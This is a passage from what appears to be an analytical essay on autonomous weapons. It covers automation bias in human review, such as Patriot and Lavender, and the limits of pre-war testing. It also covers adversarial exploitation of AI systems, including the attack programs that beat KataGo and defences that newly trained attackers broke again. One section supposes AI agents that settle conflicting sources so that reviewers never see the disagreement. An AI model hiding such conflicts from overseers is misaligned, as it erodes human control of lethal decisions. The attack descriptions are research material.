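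*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports a survey experiment on a task closer to a military decision. The participants, 9,000 adults in nine countries including the United States, China and Russia, had to say whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Some then received advice from either a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. The survey also measured each participant's knowledge of AI and experience with it.

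The participants who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. The difficulty of the task also affected how people treated the AI's advice. Since the participants were members of the public with no lives at stake, the results can't predict how a missile crew would behave. But they do suggest that a short course on an AI system could make an operator worse at checking it, by replacing wariness with confidence before the operator understands the system. Patriot training before 2003 seems to have had this effect, since it taught crews the routines but left out the known faults.

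Hawley also warns that operators who trust a system too little may interfere when many missiles arrive at once and only the computer can respond fast enough. Training therefore has to teach people when to trust the machine, which is harder than teaching them simply to trust it more or to trust it less.

### Twenty seconds in Gaza

Patriot crews had a minute because of how fast missiles fly, but reviews can also be short for reasons unrelated to physics. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, relying on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, described in +972 Magazine and Local Call how such officers used an AI system called Lavender to identify suspected militants in Gaza. According to The Cove's summary of the reports, personnel considered Lavender's recommendations for about 20 seconds before approving them, and treated them as equivalent to human analysis. Some of Abraham's sources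 said they mainly checked whether the target was a man.

The Israeli military acknowledged that Lavender existed but denied this account of it. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, said its systems are "designed to aid human analysis, not to replace it", and called the published figures "baseless in fact". It also said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. Both accounts could be partly true, since analysts may not have always followed the directives on busy nights, and the six officers' experiences may not have been typical. The military hasn't published records that would show how long the reviews took.

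The Cove's article rightly argues that an army using such recommendations on a large scale needs a defined procedure for approving them, whether an officer had 20 seconds or 200. But the disputed numbers matter more than the article suggests. In 20 seconds an officer can check a name and a sex. With 200, they could also read a summary of why the software suspects the person, and perhaps notice that the phone it relies on has changed hands. The disputed error rates matter too. On a list of 37,000 people, the largest figure in the reporting, a 10 per cent error rate means 3,700 people wrongly listed, compared with 370 at 1 per cent.

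Longer reviews would also have been possible. At 20 seconds per name, 20 officers working eight hours a day could review 37,000 names in less than two days. At five minutes per name, they would need a little over 19 days. Some attacks can't wait, for instance when a target is about to move, but reviewing a list of people is less urgent than stopping a missile approaching at 900 metres per second. If the reviews really took only 20 seconds, it was mostly because somebody had decided how many people to assign and how quickly they had to get through the list.

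### The American argument over review time, and Minab

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of US House members, that AI can shape the decisions leading up to a strike while a person stays formally responsible for the last one. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," said Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). She doubted that a person supervising several AI systems could recognise a wrong recommendation and step in before it did harm. She said that AI had cut some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes. The Pentagon treats speed as a goal, and its 2023 strategy for adopting AI asked for "fast, precise and resilient kill chains".

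A deadly strike on a school in Minab, Iran, during the war that year has become part of this argument. Military Times wrote in March that the strike cast a shadow over the Pentagon's push for AI targeting. American forces used AI to help identify targets in that war, as the Washington Post described in its account of the first 24 hours. But it has not been established whether AI proposed the school as a target, whether anyone approved it because a system recommended it, or how long a reviewer spent on it, if there was one.

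The missing details matter because different causes call for different remedies. Software might have misread an image. It might have passed on an old database entry written by human analysts, a mistake that an office without any AI could also have made. People might have chosen the target without software, or a weapon might have hit something other than its target. A longer review would help with an out-of-date entry only if the reviewer had a recent picture of the building. Until investigators publish how the target was chosen, Minab is weak evidence about automation bias, but it is a good reason to demand records of what reviewers saw and did.

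### What makes an approval worth having

The 11 Patriot engagements can serve as a rough test of what different operators would add. Nine of the alerts were for real missiles and two were for friendly aircraft. The table shows how four imaginary operators would have done on average.

| Operator | Friendly aircraft spared | Missiles let through |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses one alert in ten at random | 0.2 | 0.9 |
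| Refuses three in four false alerts and one in twenty real ones | 1.5 | 0.45 |
| Refuses everything | 2 | 9 |

Approval does more good than harm if

share of false alerts refused × number of false alerts × harm of a wrong shot

is larger than

share of real alerts refused × number of real alerts × harm of a missed target

The operator in the third row passes this test unless a missile that gets through does more than about three times as much harm as shooting down a friendly aircraft. A missile with a chemical warhead, which the coalition feared in 2003, might do that much. The operator who refuses at random does more harm than good unless shooting down a friendly aircraft is at least four and a half times as bad as letting a missile through. Asking operators to be more sceptical is therefore little use if they have nothing to base their scepticism on. These sums may also explain why governments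 accept automated fire most readily against missiles, where a refusal can lead to many deaths.

The third operator differs from the second mainly in having information that doesn't come from the system under review. The Tornado crew lacked a second identification code and a view of the airspace, and Petrov had a separate radar. The Cove suggests that a legal adviser ask whether the target is lawful on the evidence held "independent of the AI", which is the right question. It also proposes that the operator read out the software's confidence score and the commander acknowledge it. This is less useful for this purpose, because the software can give a high score even when it is wrong, and reading the score aloud doesn't check whether it is right.

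A second reviewer helps only if they can make different mistakes from the first. If each misses 30 per cent of errors and their misses are unrelated, together they miss 9 per cent. If both rely on the same misleading information, they may still miss close to 30 per cent.

Human operators may come to have less independent information. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, considers AI agents, built on language models, that combine battlefield data. Suppose a drone detects four vehicles, a patrol reports "a small convoy" and an intercepted message implies a different number. An agent can choose which source to rely on, send another sensor to look and give the commander a single account. It has then made the judgments that a reviewer would want to question, and the reviewer may never learn that the sources disagreed. Davidovic concludes that human judgment becomes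 ineffectual in those parts of an attack. She concedes that it is unclear how far armed forces have adopted such agents. Her conclusion seems too strong for a system that shows the reviewer the conflicting reports, though someone would then need time to read them.

How much time an operator needs depends on what they have to check. If it takes 40 seconds to find out whether a friendly aircraft is due on a route, an operator can't use the flight schedule with 20 seconds or with 30. When the weapon's speed fixes the deadline, people can still do some of the checking in advance. The British board's tighter criteria and the Defense Science Board's safe return corridors for friendly aircraft would both have built human judgment into the system days before anyone saw the symbol. When a missile is a minute away, this advance work is probably the most valuable thing humans can add. When the target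 is a building or a person named on a list, the commander usually sets the deadline and can change it.

An operator also needs the authority to refuse, in practice as well as formally. A Patriot crew could have held its fire, but all its training favored firing. If officers have to explain every refusal but never an approval, most will approve. Commanders can reduce this pressure by asking for reasons in both cases, and by not punishing a refusal that was sensible given what the operator knew but later turned out to be wrong. Such mistakes will happen, because an operator who never refuses a real target probably refuses few false ones.

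In Hawley's experience, a highly automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, and the official requirement for "positive human control" has often meant little more than a "warm body" at the console. He wants crews to build expertise by training on hard cases until they know when to trust the system. The Defense Science Board, in extracts Hawley quotes, also asked for exercises with "unbriefed surprises".

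Such exercises could also measure whether human approval is worth having. Trainers can mix false targets with realistic ones, without warning, and count how many of each the operators refuse, which gives the two shares in the sum above. An exercise can't reproduce the fear of a real attack, and pre-war trials have other limits, but a crew that approves every planted error in training is unlikely to catch a real one in combat. Without such a test, an army wouldn't know whether its reviewers were catching errors or only adding delay.

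## How much can testing prove before a war?

A military that stops asking people to approve attacks needs to know how often the weapon will attack the wrong target. Before a war, most of what it knows about this comes from trials. An enemy who studies the weapon can make those trials misleading by changing its tactics, but testing would be hard even if the enemy's tactics stayed the same.

### What a clean record proves

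Imagine that a new weapon goes through 300 trials without once attacking the wrong target. Its true failure rate, p, may still be above zero, because a weapon that rarely fails can get through a short test by luck. If the trials are independent, meaning that one result doesn't affect the next, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who want 95 per cent confidence look for the failure rate at which a clean record would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

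(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small failure rates the logarithm of 1 − p is almost exactly −p. Taking logarithms of both sides gives −np ≈ −3, or

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a weapon never attacks the wrong target in 300 trials, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence only that it does so no more than about 1 per cent of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If an army then used the weapon in 10,000 engagements, a 1 per cent failure rate would mean about 100 attacks on the wrong target.

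| Clean trials | Highest failure rate the trials leave open | Wrong attacks in 10,000 engagements at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | about 1,000 |
| 300 | about 1% | about 100 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | about 10 |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% | about 1 |

These rates are upper limits, not estimates. The weapon with 300 clean trials may fail only once in a million engagements, but 300 trials are too few to show that. Lowering the limit takes more trials, which are expensive. If each trial uses up a $100,000 munition, 300 trials cost $30 million and 30,000 cost $3 billion.

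A single failure raises the ceiling on the failure rate to about 4.7 ÷ n, or 1.6 per cent after 300 trials. The engineers will probably find and fix the fault. Strictly, the count should then restart from zero, however unwelcome that is to a programme manager with a deadline, because the earlier trials were of a different weapon.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers caused about 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars were no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles (3 divided by the human death rate) without a death. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need about 12.5 years. Showing that the cars were better than human drivers would take longer.

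Car makers have some advantages over weapons testers. They can test on the roads where their customers will drive, and they learn of problems earlier from minor crashes, which are far more common than fatal ones. In peacetime, an army can't test a weapon on an enemy's vehicles in the enemy's territory. But it can still learn from near misses, for example by recording each time the software came close to classifying a farm lorry as a rocket launcher.

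### Trials that resemble each other more than the war

The rule of three fails if the trials aren't independent. Suppose testers run 300 trials on one range over ten days, 30 a day. If the weapon's success depends mostly on the light and weather, the 30 trials on any one day nearly repeat each other, and the testers have something closer to ten trials than 300. Ten clean trials leave a ceiling of about 26 per cent. (The shortcut gives 30, because it is less accurate for small numbers.)

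The trials must also resemble the war. Suppose a weapon fails in 0.1 per cent of engagements in clear air and 10 per cent in fog. On a dry inland range, testers might meet fog in 6 of 300 trials, and the weapon would have about a 40 per cent chance of completing them all without a failure. If the army then fights somewhere with fog in 30 per cent of engagements, the weapon will fail about 3 per cent of the time. That is about 300 wrong attacks in 10,000, when the test seemed to set a limit of 100. The limit was correct only for the weather at the range. This difference between test and wartime conditions is called distribution shift, and it can occur without any enemy action.

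Weapons have fallen short of confident claims in combat before. *The Pentagon Is Going “AI First”* (Abou-Elias and Hartung, 2026) quotes an audit of the 1991 Gulf War by the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office). The Pentagon and its contractors had claimed that laser-guided weapons could destroy one target with one bomb. The auditors found that the air campaign used an average of 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided munitions on each target it destroyed.

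Abou-Elias and Hartung argue against the Pentagon's AI plans. The average is also a poor measure of a single guided bomb's accuracy, because it combines both kinds of munition and every kind of target. But it does show that the war did not demonstrate what the sellers had claimed.

### How conditions multiply

Testing every combination of conditions in advance is impractical. Suppose ten factors affect whether a drone recognises a vehicle: light, weather, season, terrain, type of vehicle, camouflage, viewing angle, distance, nearby traffic and the state of the camera. If each can take five levels, there are 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. At one trial a minute, day and night, testing each combination once would take more than 18 years. Bringing the upper bound on the failure rate down to 1 per cent in every combination would take almost 3 billion trials.

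Testers therefore choose which inputs to try, and *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual ways of choosing. Testers can group inputs that should produce the same kind of behaviour and try one from each group. They can concentrate on the edges between groups, where software often goes wrong. Or they can make sure every combination of a few factors appears somewhere in the test.

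Testing every pair of factor levels takes far fewer trials than testing every full combination. Ten factors with five levels each make 45 pairs of factors, and each pair has 25 combinations of levels, for a total of 1,125. Each trial covers 45 of these at once, so a few dozen well-chosen trials can cover them all. A test this small can find failures caused by one factor or by two together, such as low light with heavy camouflage.

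Testing that assumes only a few factors interact at once may miss a failure that needs four together, such as dusk, a wet road, a camouflage net and a low viewing angle. That combination makes up one in 625 of all cases, so a test of 300 randomly chosen cases has a 62 per cent chance of leaving it out. It would come up about 16 times in 10,000 engagements if every case were equally common in war, but perhaps hundreds of times in a rainy autumn campaign. Richard and colleagues caution that the assumption is unvalidated for the AI systems they study.

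### What simulation adds and assumes

Engineers can use computers to simulate trials that they can't run on a test range. GAO has recommended that the armed services plan their tests in repeated rounds using digital twins, which are detailed computer models that engineers keep up to date with data from the real weapon. That was part of a set of 13 recommendations on test policy, of which the Pentagon accepted seven, partly accepted five and rejected one, according to GAO.

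A million clean runs in a simulator would put the ceiling at three failures in a million, but only for the simulated weapon in its simulated world. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the simulator leaves out a fault that occurs in 1 per cent of real engagements, that possibility alone adds an expected 500 failures per million engagements. This is more than 150 times the ceiling from the simulated runs, and another million runs would not reduce it.

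Testers can check a simulator by having it predict the results of live trials before they run them. The rule of three applies to these checks too. If the predictions match in 300 live trials, the simulator could still be wrong in about 1 per cent of cases, so simulation alone can't prove a much lower failure rate than live trials can. To prove a much lower rate, testers need some other reason to trust the simulator. They have one for a missile's flight, because engineers understand aerodynamics well. They have much less reason to trust simulated camera images of a muddy lorry under wet leaves.

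Simulation is better for finding faults than for ruling them out. If a weapon goes wrong in the simulator, testers can stage the same situation on a range, perhaps in an afternoon, and see whether the real weapon goes wrong too. But the weapon may also have faults that appear only in situations nobody thought to simulate, and testers won't know to stage those.

### Rules that engineers can read, and software that learns

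Testers of older weapons can read the program as well as run trials. Americans who want a legal minimum of human involvement often stress this point. Americans for Responsible Innovation contrasts Aegis and Patriot, which follow IF-THEN rules that engineers wrote, with newer systems that learn from examples. In principle, an engineer can trace why a rule-based system gave a particular answer.

Suppose one rule classes an object as a missile if it approaches faster than 600 metres per second and doesn't answer an identification signal. A tester can try 599 and 601. If the code uses speed nowhere else, those two trials also settle what happens at 300 and 900, because the tester can see that the program treats 300 like 599 and 900 like 601. Reading the code lets the tester generalise from a few trials to many cases.

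Engineers build a learned recogniser differently, by showing it many labelled pictures while a computer adjusts millions of numbers until the recogniser's answers match the labels. No line of the code refers to a rocket launcher. If the software recognises a launcher from 500 metres and from 700, it will probably recognise one from 600, but nobody can confirm this by reading the numbers. Researchers have proposed ways to measure how much of a network a test has exercised, but Richard and colleagues consider these measures imperfect and hard to interpret.

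A learned recogniser can fail on pictures it hasn't seen before, even if it gives exactly the same answer every time it is shown the same picture. Americans for Responsible Innovation gives the example of a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would do badly on images of Germany or Russia because the landscape looks different. The model would also report its wrong answers with confidence, so an operator would get no warning. The group wants Congress to require suppliers to report what data they trained on and what failures they know of before they win a contract. That would at least tell a buyer if the training data included no images of Germany.

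Being able to read a program's rules doesn't guarantee that it will work correctly, because a large rule-based program also has more paths than anyone can try. Patriot's classification rules were readable, but so broad that the system classified a British jet as a missile. Investigators could at least work out which criteria had caused the error and recommend tighter ones. To correct a learned system, engineers usually have to retrain it on more examples, which may change its answers to pictures that it used to get right. However, nobody has written IF-THEN rules that reliably recognise a camouflaged lorry in a wood, so for many ground targets the choice is between learned software and a human.

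Designers can put a learned recogniser inside limits that engineers write as rules. Richard and colleagues describe "executable constraints", which check each action against a written rule before the system carries it out. A rule might forbid firing outside a marked area or after a certain hour. Testers need fairly few trials to establish that such a rule works. The rule doesn't make the recogniser more accurate inside the area, but it limits how many wrong targets the system could attack. A commander who picks an empty stretch of sea relies much more on the boundary than on the recogniser to avoid hitting the wrong thing.

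### Testing agents that plan

The Pentagon is also buying AI agents, programs that pursue a goal through many steps and choose their own sources and tools. In June 2026 it launched Agent Network, which will use agents to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options. In the announcement, the Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". Richard and colleagues asked in August whether anyone could keep such a promise.

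One study extracted 240 testing practices from 26 public documents, mainly American, British and NATO ones. It identified eight assumptions that these practices rely on about the system being tested, and argues that agents weaken all eight.

Grouping similar inputs is one testing practice that becomes less reliable. The paper describes a hypothetical agent that recommends where to send units. The agent recommends moving a maintenance unit between support areas in one case, and moving the unit that screens the main attack an hour before the attack begins in another. A tester who groups both under "unit reassignments" and tries only one may pick the harmless one.

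Another assumption is that a system stays the same until somebody changes it. An agent that tracks ships from one watch to the next also stores its own earlier guesses among the real observations. What it remembers may change its behaviour even though its software is the same version that passed the test, so nothing prompts anyone to test it again.

Long tasks cause problems even when an agent has no memory. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and a task has 20 steps, it gets all of them right only 82 per cent of the time, assuming the errors are independent. Errors often aren't independent, because each step starts from the result of the last. A test that checks only the final answer can also miss a dangerous earlier step.

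Richard and colleagues separate methods of producing evidence about agents into those that testers can use now and those that exist but that nobody has validated for agents, and they also list gaps for which they found no candidate method. Running the same task many times to measure how much the results vary seems ready for use. Using a language model to grade an agent's steps clearly needs validation, since no such grader did well on every type of task in the first benchmark with expert annotations. Nobody can yet fully specify what counts as a correct answer in open-ended military planning, so it is hard to decide what to test for.

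In their paper, Richard and colleagues mainly criticize the reasoning that connects tests to use in the field. A supplier can state a clear claim and produce plenty of test results, but those results may be poor evidence of how the agent will behave once it has new tools, new memories and other agents to work with. They think narrower claims can still be justified, such as that an agent is trustworthy for one planning task under stated conditions. They also suggest giving test evidence an expiry date.

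This seems right, but the authors inferred most of the problems from the properties of agents and did no experiments. They acknowledge that classified programmes may already have dealt with some of the gaps. Agent Network gives advice and doesn't fire weapons, so the conclusions apply more to software that advises a commander where to send a drone than to a drone with a fixed target recogniser.

### What the Pentagon requires

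Directive 3000.09 requires substantial testing before a weapon is fielded and after later changes to it. According to the Congressional Research Service, weapons must also complete engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, and be robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failure. Congress now requires notice whenever the Pentagon waives the senior review.

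The directive sets no maximum failure rate and no minimum number of trials. That is defensible, because a gun that shoots at missiles over open sea and a drone that looks for vehicles near a town shouldn't have to meet the same standard. But it gives the officials who judge the evidence a lot of discretion, and they need expert advice. Some of that advice comes from the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office is part of the working group that supports the senior reviews.

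### Cuts to the test office

The armed services run their own operational tests. The director's office sets policy, oversees the tests of major programmes and reports to Congress, so it can object when a service judges its own systems too generously. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office. Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025) reports his reasons, which were that a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that hindered quick delivery of the best systems, and that the department expected to save more than $300 million a year.

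Reports of the size of the cut vary because some are based on actual staff and others on authorised civilian posts. The order reduced the office's staff by about half, from 94 people, including 12 from the military, to 46. Authorised civilian posts fell by about three-quarters, from 126 to 30, before rising to 45 that September, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

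GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) examined the effects of the reorganisation. The remaining staff had to oversee more programmes, some in fields they didn't know, and they told the auditors that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. Military Times reports that they also pointed to gaps in electronic warfare expertise, which matters for any weapon that must work through jamming. The reorganisation also abolished the directorate that handled emerging technologies.

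The number of programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Some of the drop is routine, since programmes finish testing, merge or get cancelled, but the number had stayed between 237 and 266 for the previous four years. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes on a fast-track route that skips some of the usual steps. The office's staff feared that the services could use that route to avoid legally required tests. GAO identified a risk but didn't confirm any case of a faulty weapon reaching troops.

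Outsiders can also see less of what the office finds. By August 2026 it had taken its public reports offline, including some that had been available for years, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). An official explained that adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses. The worry is reasonable, because an enemy can use a list of conditions in which a weapon fails. Critics suspect that the Pentagon wanted less scrutiny while it was asking for record budgets. Either way, Congress and the public lose information, and so do rivals, who would have more reason to show restraint if they knew how often such weapons go wrong.

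Hegseth's stated reasons for the cuts were mostly efficiency and speed. He said in November 2025 that the Pentagon meant "to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk", which means accepting more weapons that turn out badly so that troops don't have to fight without them. That argument depends on having an enemy, but not on the enemy having removed its own human operators, and it applies equally to equipment that isn't autonomous, such as trucks. The cuts are good evidence that an administration in a hurry will reduce independent oversight of testing, but weaker evidence that competition from a rival's autonomous weapons made it do so.

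### Gallego's questions and the new buying model

The revision of Directive 3000.09 that President Trump ordered in June could change the test requirements. In a letter to Hegseth a week later, Gallego (2026) asked about safeguards under any version that "compresses test, evaluation, verification, and validation". He asked six questions in all and wanted answers within two weeks. Four followed up his warnings about friendly fire, civilian deaths, enemy manipulation and the loss of foreign bases. Of the other two, one asked whether allies had been told about autonomous weapons on their territory, and the other asked who was responsible for limiting civilian harm and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had staff for it.

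These are sensible questions, but a department could answer all six by describing its procedures. None of them covers how many trials a weapon must pass, in what conditions, or what failure rate the Pentagon would accept. Such numbers would be harder to give but more informative.

The Pentagon's new plan for buying autonomous weapons emphasises testing. Its planners promise that systems "will not be declared ready on paper", MeriTalk reports, but their October letter doesn't specify when operational testing will begin. The National Law Review expects a joint task force to handle operational testing, training and deployment. An organisation that both tests and deploys weapons will understand what troops need, but it will also have reasons to want the weapons to pass.

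Choosing weapons by competition also creates a statistical problem. Suppose ten companies each enter a weapon that attacks the wrong target 5 per cent of the time, and each weapon gets 30 trials. Each has about a 21 per cent chance of a clean record, and the chance that at least one of the ten gets one is about 91 per cent. If one does, the judges would pick a winner that looks perfect but is no better than the rest. If the schedule allows, they can avoid this by testing the winner again and judging it only on the new results.

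### What delay costs

Hegseth has a serious argument for faster approval, since soldiers can die while a useful weapon waits. In a memo of 28 September 2026 on defences against drones, he told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Under the memo, legal reviews of counter-drone weapons should take no more than 10 days once the reviewers have the information they need. Where tests point to a low or manageable risk, officials are to give interim approval while the paperwork continues. A spokesperson for the counter-drone task force, quoted by Vincent (2026) in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, said it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat". Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues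 ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November.

Some of these changes reduce safety only slightly. The memo stops the services from repeating a safety review of the same system for the same use unless something important has changed, and a second identical review would probably find nothing new. Accepting another service's test results is riskier, because the climate and surroundings may differ even when the threat is the same.

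ExecutiveGov gives no estimate of how many people slow approvals have killed, but the argument doesn't need a large number to work. More testing saves lives if

chance of a hidden fault × chance that the tests find it × deaths it would cause

is larger than

lives the weapon would save each month × months of delay

Suppose a gun that shoots down drones would save five soldiers a month, and further tests would take six months. Waiting for the tests would mean 30 more deaths. If there is one chance in ten that the gun has a fault that would kill 50 people before anyone corrected it, and the tests would find that fault nine times in ten, testing would save 4.5 lives on average, so the army should field the gun now. But if the fault would kill 1,000 people, perhaps because every gun of that type shares it and the guns are stationed near busy airports, testing would save 90 lives on average, and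 the army should wait.

The argument for speed is therefore strongest for a defensive weapon in an ongoing war, if a fault could do little damage. It is weaker in peacetime, when a delay leads to deaths only if war starts before the tests are over or if the delay leaves the army short of weapons when war starts. It is weakest for a weapon that the army plans to field in thousands of copies with nobody approving its attacks, because a shared fault could do the most harm there.

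With interim approval, an army can send a few guns to the places where drones are killing people, keep a human in the loop there, and go on testing. It would also learn far more from ten thousand engagements in the field than from 300 on a range, provided someone records what each gun fired at and checks afterwards whether it was the right target.

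## Why can an adapting enemy defeat a weapon that passed its tests?

Testers choose the conditions in which they try a weapon and usually report its average performance across them. An enemy looks for the conditions in which the weapon does worst and tries to fight in them. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that this is a reason to keep people involved, because however well a system does in testing, "we don't know what the enemy is going to do".

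### Averages and worst cases

Suppose a weapon may meet 100 different conditions, all equally common in its tests. In 95 of them it fails 1 per cent of the time. In the other five, perhaps combinations of poor light and heavy camouflage, it fails 60 per cent of the time. The average failure rate is

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 60% = 3.95%

so the weapon succeeds in about 96 per cent of tests. Now suppose the enemy learns which five conditions are bad and manages to create one of them in 80 per cent of encounters. The success rate becomes

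0.2 × 99% + 0.8 × 40% = 51.8%

The tests were accurate and the weapon is unchanged, but the enemy has changed the conditions the weapon faces. Unlike the fog in the earlier example, this distribution shift is deliberate, and the enemy chooses the worst one it can find. This is one reason e, the loss from machine errors in the game between two rival states, may be higher in war than in peacetime trials.

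Testing could have revealed the problem, but only if the testers had thought to include the bad conditions. If they ran 300 trials spread evenly over the 100 conditions, 15 trials would fall in the five bad ones, and about nine of those would fail. The other 285 trials would produce about three failures. Anyone who looked at the results condition by condition would probably notice the difference, but someone who saw only the overall success rate of 96 per cent would not.

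The enemy also has to find the bad conditions. If it didn't know which ones were bad and tried the 100 conditions one by one, it would need about 17 tries on average to find a bad one. That might take years in a war with a few engagements a month, but only days in a war with thousands a month. Soldiers under attack do better than random guessing, because the survivors notice what saved them.

*When Actions Disappear* (2026) compares the effects of bad luck and deliberate attack in simplified card games. A game-playing program lost some of its available moves, chosen either at random or by an adversary. The adversary's choices did 2.2 times as much harm as random ones in a game with 50 possible states, and 4.8 times as much in one with 5,531. These games are far simpler than a battlefield, so the ratios don't carry over to weapons. But within this family of games, random trials were a worse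 guide to the harm from a deliberate attack when the game was more complicated.

### How a weak player beat KataGo

The most carefully controlled evidence comes from Go, a board game in which two players compete to surround territory with stones. KataGo, an open-source Go program that learned mainly by playing against itself, plays better than the best humans. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo.

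The attacker learned by playing against fixed copies of KataGo, first weaker versions and then stronger ones. It could find out how KataGo's network would respond to any position, but it couldn't read the numbers inside the network. During a game it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

The first attacker learned to make KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The attacker won 99.9 per cent of its games against a version of KataGo that didn't look ahead, and its training used 0.13 per cent as much computation as KataGo's. When the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched program.

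The researchers repeated the training against the patched version, and the new attacker found a different weakness. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won 97 per cent of 1,000 games against the original KataGo, even when KataGo looked far enough ahead to be much stronger than any human. KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games when it searched far deeper, at a depth where each move would take more than an hour on a good home computer.

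The attacker was a poor Go player and lost to human amateurs. KataGo's excellent record against ordinary opponents was therefore almost no guide to how it would do against this one. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent until shortly before it lost the ring, so a supervisor who relied on that estimate would have stepped in too late.

Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited either weakness before they did. Their purpose-built attacker found a flaw that three years of expert use had not exposed. A member of the team who plays Go at expert level then studied the attacker's games and used the same flaw to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90 per cent of games, without a computer's help.

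### Defences against known and new attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began including positions from the ring attack in a small share of its practice games. The old attacker won none of 50 games against a version released in May 2023, so by the rule of three, its true win rate against that version was probably no more than about 6 per cent. That limit applied only to the old attacker. After Wang and colleagues trained it further against the newer versions, it won 47 per cent of 400 games, even though KataGo searched much more deeply in those games than in the earlier 50.

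Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences by training new attackers against each. The first was KataGo's existing training on known attack positions, which had gone on for a year. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and KataGo learned to resist its attacks. For the third, they built a new Go program with a different kind of neural network.

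| Defence | Against older attacks | Against a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on known attack positions | Defended well | Lost 91% of games to a new trick and 65% to a new version of the ring attack |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Lost a few per cent of games | Lost 81% |
| Different kind of network | Lost 2.5% to the original attacker | Lost 78% |

The results of these matches depended on how much the defended program searched. The attacker with the 81 per cent record won only 4 per cent of games when the program examined eight times as many positions per move, so the nine rounds had made the program harder to beat. But the last attacker from those rounds still won 42 per cent of games when the program searched much more deeply.

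The attackers used much less computing than the programs they attacked. The one that won 91 per cent of its games used 6 per cent as much as KataGo's training, and the one that won 81 per cent used less than 5 per cent as much as the defended program. But once someone had found an attack, learning to resist it took little computing. Over the nine rounds, the search for attacks took 18 times as much computing as the defence. Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program safe, though nobody had shown this.

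Later work fits the same pattern. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined two kinds of network to help a Go program use information from the whole board. In 720 games that began with a ring on the board, the old attacker's success rate fell from 70 to 24 per cent. This is progress against a known attack, but they did not train a new attacker against their program. When KataGo's developers had earlier cut the old attacker's wins to zero, further training enabled it to win again.

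Tseng and colleagues also suggested training programs against a varied population of opponents. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tried this in the video game Street Fighter. These programs were generally harder to exploit than one trained without a learning opponent, but a new attacker eventually won more than half its games against each of them. Human players could also beat them fairly consistently with simple tactics.

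*Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) reports an experiment closer to machines in the field, in which a humanoid robot carried out missions while an attacker and a defender revised their programs in response to earlier results. The robot completed all eight missions in which it was not attacked. With no defender, attacks disrupted 30 of 40 missions. When the defender adapted too, the robot reached its goal in 25 of 120 runs.

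In 90 of those 120 runs, the attacker used attacks that had already worked on the undefended robot, and the defence stopped the attack in only 11. In the other 30, the attacks had failed against the undefended robot, yet the defended robot reached its goal only 14 times. Some of those failures may be due to chance, but the defences may also have made the robot easier to disrupt in ways that runs without an attack didn't reveal.

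*Position* (2025), a paper on the security of AI models, describes a similar cycle in the wider field, in which researchers propose a defence against one attack and others then break it with a different one. Defenders have to cover every route because an attacker needs only one that is undefended.

The Go results are strong evidence that excellent average performance doesn't protect a system from a determined opponent, but weak evidence about how soon an enemy would find a particular weapon's flaw. An enemy usually can't play millions of practice games against a copy of a drone. It sees a limited number of encounters and often can't tell why a drone missed, so adaptation should be slower in war than in a laboratory, unless the enemy captures working weapons and learns from them. But a Go program is also easier to defend than a weapon, because a player has at most 361 points on which to place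 a stone and both sides see the whole board.

### Eight Marines and a detector

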